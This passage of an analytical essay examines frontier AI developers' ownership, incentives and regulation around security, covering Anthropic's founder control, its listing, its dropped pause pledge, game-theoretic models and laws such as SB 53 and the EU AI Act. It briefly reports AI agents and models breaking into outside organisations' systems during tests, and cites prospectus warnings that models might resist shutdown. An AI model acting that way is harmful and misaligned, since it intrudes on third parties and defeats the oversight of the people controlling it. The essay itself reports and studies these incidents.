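The founders could use the same freedom to spend too little. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the prospectus warns that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from other shareholders', and that their votes don't depend on their economic stakes. Anthropic has also used an exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee that oversees governance and board nominations. If the founders came to believe speed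 mattered more than security, outside shareholders could only object or sell their shares.

Outside shareholders sometimes ask for more caution. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta had for years resisted shareholder activists who raised such concerns at its annual meetings. The case counts against the idea that public investors always want safety cut and founders always defend it, though the settlement doesn't prove that the activists' proposals would have prevented the harm.

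Anthropic's defenders can reply that it spreads power more widely than Meta. Four of the seven founders have to agree on how to use the Class F share, and the trust chooses most of the board. That should prevent one person's bad judgement from deciding everything. It protects less against a mistake all the founders share, since they have worked together since 2021, and some for more than a decade.

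### The founders' own money

Each founder holds about 243 million Class A shares, worth around $20 billion at the $83 offer price. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The trustees receive fees but no shares.

Critics argue that founders with fortunes like these will protect the share price. How much this incentive matters depends on the decision. Suppose a security measure would save strangers $5 billion but cost Anthropic's shareholders $500 million. The founders together own about 10 per cent of the company, so each would lose roughly $7 million, including $1.4 million of the money they intend to keep. That is a tiny share of each founder's total wealth, and of the part they intend to keep, so anyone who cared even a little about the strangers would accept the loss.

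A long delay, however, could let a rival overtake Anthropic. If that reduced the company's value by 10 per cent, each founder's holding would fall by about $2 billion. Under the pledge, only $400 million of that would be a personal loss, but a founder who wants the charities to receive the money may mind the rest just as much. Personal wealth is therefore a poor explanation for a missing network check, but a more plausible one for reluctance to slow the whole company.

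The founders' shares also give them a strong reason to prevent the theft of weights. They may have to wait up to a year after the listing to sell, longer than most other holders, and until then they can't avoid a loss by selling before the public learns of it. As in the previous section, though, holding shares for longer gives an owner more reason to prevent the company's losses but no more reason to prevent anyone else's.

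### Commitments that need growth

Anthropic's computing contracts limit the founders' freedom more than any outside shareholder can. According to The Tech Portal, the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. At that rate, the payments due within twelve months would use up all of its revenue, leaving nothing for salaries.

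Anthropic can easily pay that bill. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The listing then raised $91.6 billion before fees, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026), and a private sale of shares raised another $26 billion, bringing the total to about $249 billion. Anthropic will have to meet the remaining commitments of roughly $646 billion mostly from future revenue or new borrowing.

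The contracts therefore do little to deter the founders from spending another billion on security or accepting a six-week delay, but they strongly deter them from keeping the company at its present size for several years. If much tighter security permanently slowed research, the founders would have to choose between that security and the growth their contracts assume, even with 50.1 per cent of the votes.

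Guaranteed computing helps Anthropic afford good security, because a developer with little revenue could pay for neither. Growth also gives the company more to protect. But it would still have to make most of the payments for that computing even if it slowed down.

### Who can enforce a public benefit

A public-benefit duty helps directors who already want to protect strangers. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a defence that the founders of Craigslist had set up against a shareholder, eBay, to preserve the classified-advertising site's community-minded culture. The court said directors of an ordinary company could not adopt such a policy if its aim was to avoid making money for shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation have a better answer when a shareholder sues over money spent on other people.

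Even directors of ordinary companies rarely need a public-benefit duty to justify security spending. American courts give them wide freedom to judge what is good for the company, and a board can nearly always argue that better security reduces the risk of lawsuits and lost customers. The duty therefore helps most with expensive measures that clearly will not pay for themselves, which are also the measures that matter most for outsiders.

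The balancing requirement gives outsiders almost no direct protection, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it. At a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For Anthropic at $126 a share, $2 million is about 16,000 shares, which a modest investment fund could buy. A hospital attacked with a stolen model has no claim under this rule, because the directors owe it no duty.

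Even if a shareholder sues, directors meet the duty if their decision was informed and free of conflicts of interest, and if a person of ordinary sound judgement could have approved it. Since experts disagree about the measures at RAND's higher security levels, a board could reject most of those measures and still meet the duty. A Delaware public benefit corporation must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its purpose, but the law doesn't require an independent audit of the report.

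Attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI made its commitments to two of them, so its arrangement has an enforcer outside the company. That could be an advantage over Anthropic. But an attorney general is an elected politician with many other duties and few experts on protecting model weights. OpenAI's directors have been subject to the stricter duty since October 2025, and the company's agents still broke into Hugging Face nine months later. The incident shows that the duty can't replace technical controls, though one incident doesn't show that the directors broke it.

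Anthropic relies on internal enforcement. The trust can remove most of the directors without proving anything to a court, which makes it much more powerful than a shareholder's lawsuit. It is hard to say whether it would do so over a security budget. Trustees serve part-time, depend on managers for information and would face joint opposition from the founders and employees if they went too far.

### Anthropic's shares as a test of investors

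Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 gave investors an unusual chance to judge a frontier developer that had described its own dangers. CBS News counted 93 pages of risks in the 335-page filing, including theft by hackers and insiders and the possibility that models could enter other people's systems or resist being shut down. David Hsu of the Wharton School pointed out that Anthropic wanted investors' money for a race towards AI that acts more independently, even though it admitted that safety might not keep up.

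Investors bought the shares eagerly. Anthropic had expected to sell them for $70 to $78 each but raised the price to $83. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day of trading at $97.17, about 17 per cent above the offer price. The main US share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day.

| Date (2026) | Price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 | Offer price |
| 19 November | $97.17 | Close on the first day |
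| 25 November | $73.85 | Lowest price of the day; the shares closed at $82.79 |
| 27 November | $91.88 | Close |
| 30 November | $106.45 | Close, after Anthropic announced its delay to improve security |
| 4 December | $126.00 | Close |

The warnings contained little information about Anthropic in particular, so we can't conclude that investors read them and decided the risks were small. Prospectuses usually list every risk the company can think of, partly because a shareholder who loses money will find it harder to complain about a danger that the company disclosed. A buyer couldn't tell from a general warning about spies how many employees can copy the weights.

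Even if investors were well informed, the risk of theft would barely affect the share price. Suppose a theft would cost shareholders $100 billion and has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. Over ten years, ignoring discounting, the expected loss is $20 billion. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue, which implies roughly 18 billion shares. The risk of theft would therefore lower the value of each share by about $1.10. Early analysts' figures differed by far more than that, from Morningstar's fair value estimate of $92 to Melius Research's two-year target of $155.

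The price also reflects buyers who weren't judging risk. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that funds tracking an index might buy up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer by the end of the year. These funds have to buy a company's shares when it enters their index, however secure the company is. An analyst quoted in the article thought some other buyers just didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company.

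The shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the security delay, but other news may explain the rise. The German market report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) claims that investors took the delay as a sign of strength. It also mentions that MSCI added Anthropic to its main world indexes and that an analyst predicted strong revenue growth. The shares had already risen 11 per cent on the previous trading day, before the announcement.

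An event study can't separate these causes either, because Anthropic had been listed for only six trading days before the announcement, far too few to establish how its shares usually move. There was also no close comparison, since Alphabet and Meta are listed but earn most of their money from advertising. *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (finanzen.at, 2026) describes two more events that could move the share price in December. Anthropic would join the Russell 1000 index after trading on 11 December, and existing holders could sell up to 303 million more shares from 15 December.

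Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation. The strong demand makes a very large discount unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one, because nobody knows what the shares of an otherwise identical company without that status would have sold for.

The most serious danger may not affect the share price even in theory. thezvi remarks that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. An investor who fears such a disaster gains nothing by selling Anthropic to buy something else, because the alternative would be worthless too. The share price could therefore be accurate and still not reflect whether the company spends enough to prevent the worst outcome.

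### Control and conduct after an incident

If control mattered a great deal, developers with a public-benefit structure would probably respond to security failures differently from those controlled by one founder. But the record for the six developers is short, and some of the failures are hardly comparable.

| Developer | Failure | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models entered three organisations' systems, starting in April 2026 | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced the break-ins on 30 July |
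| OpenAI | Agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini entered three companies' systems in May 2026 | Google disclosed it on 18 September, after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal* |
| Meta | Its Muse model entered another company's systems during a test | Meta confirmed it on 5 August and blamed a configuration error |
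| xAI | Somebody changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok without permission in May 2025 | Users noticed strange replies; xAI gave an explanation within about two days |
| DeepSeek | A database containing users' chats was open to the Internet in January 2025 | The security firm Wiz found it, told DeepSeek, which closed it promptly, and then published the finding |

How quickly a developer disclosed a security problem seems to depend more on whether outsiders had noticed it than on who owned the developer. Outsiders had already noticed the problems at OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, and these companies reacted within days. Anthropic took about three months, and Google about four, to disclose break-ins that the victims apparently had not made public. The dates for the 2026 cases come mostly from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

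How Anthropic and Google disclosed their break-ins gives some support to the idea that ownership matters. Anthropic searched its own records and announced what it found, while Google disclosed its break-ins after a newspaper began asking questions. But Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, when any developer would have had reason to check its own tests. And nobody outside Google knows whether it would have disclosed the break-ins without the newspaper's questions.

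Later decisions don't clearly separate the developers either. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two public benefit corporations, both gave up weeks of training. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic then fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei called representative of what AI was uncovering across the industry. Anthropic's founders could do all this without asking other shareholders. But OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, which suggests that employees can matter as much as the people at the top. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation ordered any of these steps.

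Even a perfect pattern across six companies would prove very little. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places in a ranking of the six by how well they had behaved. There are fifteen ways to choose two companies out of six, so this would happen by luck about 7 per cent of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5 per cent before they take a result seriously. If they tried three unrelated measures of good behaviour and reported whichever looked best, at least one would give a perfect result by luck about 19 per cent of the time.

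Developers with different owners also differ in many other ways. Alphabet has run large, secure data centres for far longer than Anthropic has existed. DeepSeek works under a different government. A developer that tests its models' hacking skills more often will also have more break-ins to report. The Meta incident happened in a test run by an outside firm, Irregular, and Anthropic's break-ins also occurred in tests with a partner, so a developer's choice of contractors may affect security as much as who sits on its board.

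It is also uncertain whether the trust causes Anthropic to spend more on security. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, and then designed a company with a trust. If Anthropic now spends more on security than an ordinary company would, its founders' beliefs may explain both the spending and the trust. The same trust might achieve little at a company whose founders cared less about safety, particularly if they and their staff could overrule it.

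## Competition, and whether common rules change the choice

Frontier developers compete largely by releasing better models sooner, and many security measures take time. If two developers have equally good models and one spends three months moving its researchers onto an isolated network, the other can win customers in the meantime. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) warn that developers may therefore treat security as a costly constraint, especially if they believe their rivals are neglecting it too.

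Competition can also improve security. A bank choosing between two equally good models may prefer the supplier with fewer leaks, if it can tell which one that is. Secrets are more worth protecting when rivals could profit from them, and a developer with no rivals would have little commercial reason to hide its training methods.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a market worth 100, in arbitrary units. High security costs 15, and a developer that adopts it alone loses sales worth 20 to the other. A developer with weak security bears expected losses of 25. The table gives A's earnings first and B's second.

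| | B has weak security | B has high security |
|---|---|---|
| A has weak security | 75, 75 | 95, 65 |
| A has high security | 65, 95 | 85, 85 |

A earns 10 more with weak security than with high security, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose weak security and earn 75 each. Both should welcome a common rule requiring high security, because each would then earn 85.

Now suppose weak security costs its owner only 10. Both developers earn 90 with weak security and would earn 85 under the rule, so they oppose it. Even a developer with no rivals would refuse to spend 15 to avoid a loss of 10, so competition isn't the problem here. If weak security at each developer also costs strangers 50, the rule is still well worth having, because for each developer it saves strangers 50 at a net cost to the developer of 5.

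| Owner's expected loss from weak security | What each developer does without a rule | Attitude to a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15 | Chooses weak security | Opposes it |
| 15 to 35 | Chooses weak security | Supports it |
| Above 35 | Chooses high security | Indifferent |

A developer's support for binding rules is therefore some evidence that competition is holding security back, and its opposition is some evidence that the losses fall mainly on others. But a developer may also support a rule because it would drive out a rival. Suppose a smaller rival with sales of 30 can't afford the 15 and would have to close. A large developer that expected to take over those sales would earn 115 under the rule instead of 90, and would support it even though weak security costs it only 10. A developer can also praise a rule in public because it expects the rule never to pass.

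The incentives change if customers can see which developer is more secure. Suppose a developer that adopts high security alone gains 10 in sales instead of losing 20, and weak security again costs a developer 10. Each developer then does better with high security whatever the other does. Both end up with 85, although they would have earned 90 if they had agreed to keep weak security. Competition in this case produces more security than the developers would have chosen together.

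Developers also compete repeatedly, so they might maintain high security without a rule if each expects the other to retaliate. In the first version of the game, a developer that cheats by lowering its security gains 10 a year until the other notices, then loses 10 a year afterwards. If both discount the future at 15 per cent a year, cheating doesn't pay as long as the other would notice within about five years. But security is hard to see from outside, so cheating could go unnoticed for longer. Cooperation also fails if one developer expects to win the whole market before anyone notices.

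A rule that binds only some competitors has a similar weakness. If the law requires high security from the two developers but not from a foreign rival, the rule leaves them better off only if the rival takes less than 10 in sales from each. Mitch and colleagues raise this concern about Chinese developers, which might not face equally strict standards.

### Tsoy's model of suppliers and their customers

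The developers in the game sell directly to the public, but in practice many customers are companies that build products on a developer's model and compete with one another. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier of a language model and several such companies, for example travel agencies that use a chatbot.

The supplier first decides how much to spend on making its model safer. It then bargains separately with each firm over a fee. Each firm adds safety training of its own and decides how much to sell. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, cost the firm that uses the model. Its cost for each unit it sells is:

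a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b measures how much poor training adds to it. The firm's own safety data is k and the supplier's is n. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the supplier's general data helps less with the firm's particular task, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents.

Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. The switch raises that firm's profit but not the industry's total.

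By Tsoy's formulas, if five firms sell moderately similar products (halfway along the model's scale) and β equals 1, they bring the safety training behind each product to about 53 per cent above the level that maximises industry profit. That is still about 3 per cent below the best level for the companies and their customers together, leaving out any harm the accidents do to customers. Fiercer competition can also lower investment, because it leaves each firm with less profit to protect.

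The supplier may invest too little in safety. Its safety work helps every firm, but it bargains with each one separately after it has spent the money, so it captures only part of the benefit. Suppose an improvement costs $6 million and saves five firms $2 million each. With equal bargaining power and flat subscription fees, the supplier would collect only $5 million, so it declines to make the improvement. The firms would be willing to pay the $6 million between them, but no single negotiation covers them all. Per-token fees weaken the incentive further.

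| Intervention | Effect on safety in the model | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the firms' products | Rises if the standard exceeds what they already do | Firms may stop using AI |
| Minimum standard for the supplier's model | The supplier does more; firms may do less, but the total never falls | The supplier may leave the market |
| Larger fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits and slower adoption |
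| Subsidies | Rises if they go to the firms, or to the supplier where the firms invest nothing | Public money |

Tsoy's model is about training data, but part of it also applies to security. Tsoy points out that the accident formula is mathematically the same as one of Gordon and Loeb's curves for the chance of a breach. The bargaining problem also arises with leaks of customer data. If a developer's weak security exposes the clients of fifty law firms, all fifty firms would benefit from better protection, but the developer may not be able to charge them for the full benefit.

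The model fits weight theft poorly, because most of the victims are neither the supplier nor its customers, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. It also doesn't include a race between suppliers. In an appendix, Tsoy suggests that adding suppliers would lower fees and wouldn't change safety investment. But in that version suppliers and firms pair up before anyone invests, so a supplier can't lose customers by taking longer. Critics of the AI race worry about that loss, so Tsoy's results neither support nor refute their argument.

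### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The change affected future security more than present security. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. But it now lists RAND's SL4, the level meant to stop ordinary operations by leading state hackers, only as a recommendation for the whole industry.

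Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the company's case for asking others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible without collective action, whereas ASL-3 had been feasible at a reasonable cost. In the new policy, Anthropic also argues that it would lose its ability to do safety research if it fell behind less careful developers.

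Anthropic illustrated the third reason with RAND's statement that SL5 was "currently not possible". That is a poor example of a competition problem, since a developer with no rivals couldn't buy technology that doesn't exist either. SL4 is a better example, because its delays and restrictions would slow the first developer to adopt it. If Anthropic's account is right, the company belongs in the middle row of the game's table, among developers that would accept high security if their rivals did too.

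Anthropic's old pledge already allowed exceptions. In 2023 the company could relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund therefore describe the latest change as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if others didn't follow. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do the same, or if it has a clear lead.

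The starting point could matter a great deal. Developers can all maintain high security if they begin with it and each drops it only when another does. But if each waits for another to raise security first, none will, even though all of them would prefer high security.

Anthropic partly makes up for this with a new promise. If it has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at similar cost. In the game, if B knows that A will match it, B is choosing between 75 for both and 85 for both, so it adopts high security. But A could then earn 95 by breaking its promise. Anthropic's wording leaves it some room to do that, because it would judge for itself what counts as strong evidence and similar cost.

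Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones, though he admits that readers could easily mistake the policy for a binding promise. A commenter on the post quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which said that developers would delay their models "if needed". The commenter thought it would be odd if this had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

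The critical post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* considers how far Anthropic broke its promises and whether it benefited from people believing them. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, as saying he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever had the slightest faith in the policy.

Williams and Freund worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They think a real pause would have been a believable warning because it required a sacrifice, and that it might have pushed others to act. They expect much less effect from a published report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high and then justifies going ahead. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without adopting risk reports like Anthropic's new ones.

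They nevertheless became more favourable to the change as they studied it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but a company that found the old promise inconvenient would say the same thing. Anthropic's six-week delay in November shows that it will accept some disadvantage on its own. So competition may rule out the most expensive measures, but it is a weak excuse for skipping those that take a few weeks.

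### What developers say about binding rules

If competition really is the obstacle, a developer should want a law that binds its competitors. Williams and Freund make this point against Anthropic, which they thought had done less to obtain stronger regulation than its own argument called for.

Anthropic does say that effective government involvement is necessary and achievable. It promised to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", with rules that become stricter as the risk grows, and in November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for regulation. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulatory input. DeepMind similarly said of security that the whole field would have to adopt SL4 together.

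Developers' reactions to an actual bill are a better test. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to protect them against theft and misuse. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government, not individual states, should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk said California should probably pass it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later Anthropic endorsed its successor, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

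These reactions fit the game only loosely. Anthropic behaved roughly like a developer held back by competition. The opponents may have expected to bear little of the loss from weak security, but they had other possible reasons. SB 1047 covered much more than security, and Meta, which published its models' weights at the time, had little use for a duty to guard them. Musk had warned about AI for years, but xAI was also behind the leaders and could have gained from a law that slowed them.

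### Could better security speed up the race?

One argument is that protecting weights could make a race between two countries more dangerous. If the loser can quickly steal the winner's model, winning brings little advantage over losing. Good security makes the lead last, so both sides have more reason to hurry.

Suppose two countries are in an AI race. If the loser can't steal the winner's model weights, the winner gains 100 and the loser gains nothing. If it can, the winner gains 60 and the loser gains 40. A crash programme that raises a country's chance of winning by ten percentage points is then worth 10 to that country if the weights are secure, but only 2 if they aren't. If the programme costs 5, the country will start it only if the weights are secure.

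But security also makes it safer to slow down. A developer six months ahead of its rivals could spend three of those months on testing and still be in front. If a rival can copy its latest model at any time, the developer has no such lead, and it may rush to use the model before somebody steals it. Better security therefore probably encourages racing when competitors are close together and allows more caution when one is well ahead.

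The argument is mainly about rival states. It is not a reason to leave weights exposed to criminals, because a criminal's copy would not make any country less eager to win. But it suggests that a government that pays for very strong security should also consider how its rivals will respond, especially if they have no agreement on the pace of development.

### What the law now requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. But the law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer could satisfy this part of it by describing and maintaining security close to RAND's SL2.

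SB 53 therefore makes developers' promises enforceable but doesn't require them all to promise the same things. It may encourage developers to promise less, since a modest framework is easier to obey. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so this incentive doesn't necessarily explain the change in its main policy. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far less than a long delay would cost.

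Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so this rule doesn't require developers to report a foreign intelligence service's theft of a model if nobody is hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and is similar, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits, which could help developers trust one another to keep to a common standard if auditors test the controls as well as read the paperwork.

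The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to adequately protect both the model and the buildings and machines that hold it. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its central security commitment, as quoted by METR, is to protect a model throughout its life so that the risk from theft or unauthorised access is "acceptable". They must also say which kinds of attacker their defences should stop, and report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

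OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, which for Anthropic would be about $2 billion if its revenue continued for a year at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Suppose a developer could save $100 million by leaving out a required measure and had a 20 per cent chance of being caught. A $2 billion fine would cost it $400 million on average, more than it saved, whereas a $1 million fine would cost it only $200,000 on average.

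Even in Europe, the words "adequate" and "acceptable" leave a lot to the judgement of developers and regulators. None of these laws yet requires every frontier developer to reach SL3 or SL4, so they are weaker than the common rule in the game.

### Lessons from older rules

Mitch and colleagues studied how the United States enforces security in other industries, including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They found that successful enforcement needs clear requirements, a way to check compliance, consequences for those who don't comply, and an organisation with enough authority and staff.

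The electricity industry shows the limits of voluntary rules. Electricity companies depend on one another, because one company's failure can black out several states, so they had good reason to agree on standards. An industry body ran a voluntary scheme for years, but some companies didn't follow it. After the 2003 blackout, the industry body pressed for legal powers, and in 2005 Congress let it penalise companies that broke the rules.

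Organisations that certify themselves often don't do what they claim to do. The US health department at first relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess their own protection of patients' data. When it audited a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also let its contractors certify themselves. In 2019 auditors found that some didn't require a second factor at login. Many contractors now need an independent assessment.

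Outside checks can also fail. Researchers found that some scanners used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates. Several experts told Mitch and colleagues that detailed rules were too rigid, and one said they encourage companies to tick boxes instead of thinking about security as a whole. Dourado similarly fears that companies would relabel existing staff to satisfy a regulator. Looser rules, which set a goal and let each company decide how to reach it, avoid some of these problems. But they give companies more room to underspend, and the regulator needs more expertise to judge their plans.

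Rules also go out of date. The chemical industry's regulator hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, and its legal authority expired in 2023. Rules on AI security would age much faster. Rules can also shut out small companies. Defence contractors with fewer than 50 employees reported that security requirements were a serious barrier to winning government work. A frontier developer with billions of dollars can afford a compliance department, but a start-up trying to catch up may not.

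Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to govern AI security and give their own judgement of each.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards for all high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Standards for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
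| Self-regulation with help from government | Low | Low | Low |

They didn't have enough data on breaches to say which of the older schemes produced the best security, so the table is informed opinion. They recommend choosing mainly based on how dangerous AI seems and how far market incentives can be trusted.

The game suggests that the choice between industry certification and government rules depends on who bears the losses from weak security. If developers themselves lose enough to want a common standard, certification run by the industry could work, as the payment card companies' scheme partly has. Its members need a way to catch cheats, but they share an interest in doing so. If most of the loss falls on strangers, developers would have reason to keep the standard low, and only a government could make it strict. Leaks of customer data are more like the first case, and theft by a foreign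 state is more like the second.

A regulator of frontier AI would have the advantage of overseeing far fewer organisations than the regulators that Mitch and colleagues studied. The health department's rules cover more than a million organisations, and at one point it had only 60 investigators. Inspectors could visit every frontier developer each year and try to break in. Hiring people good enough to succeed would be harder, because the developers pay so well.
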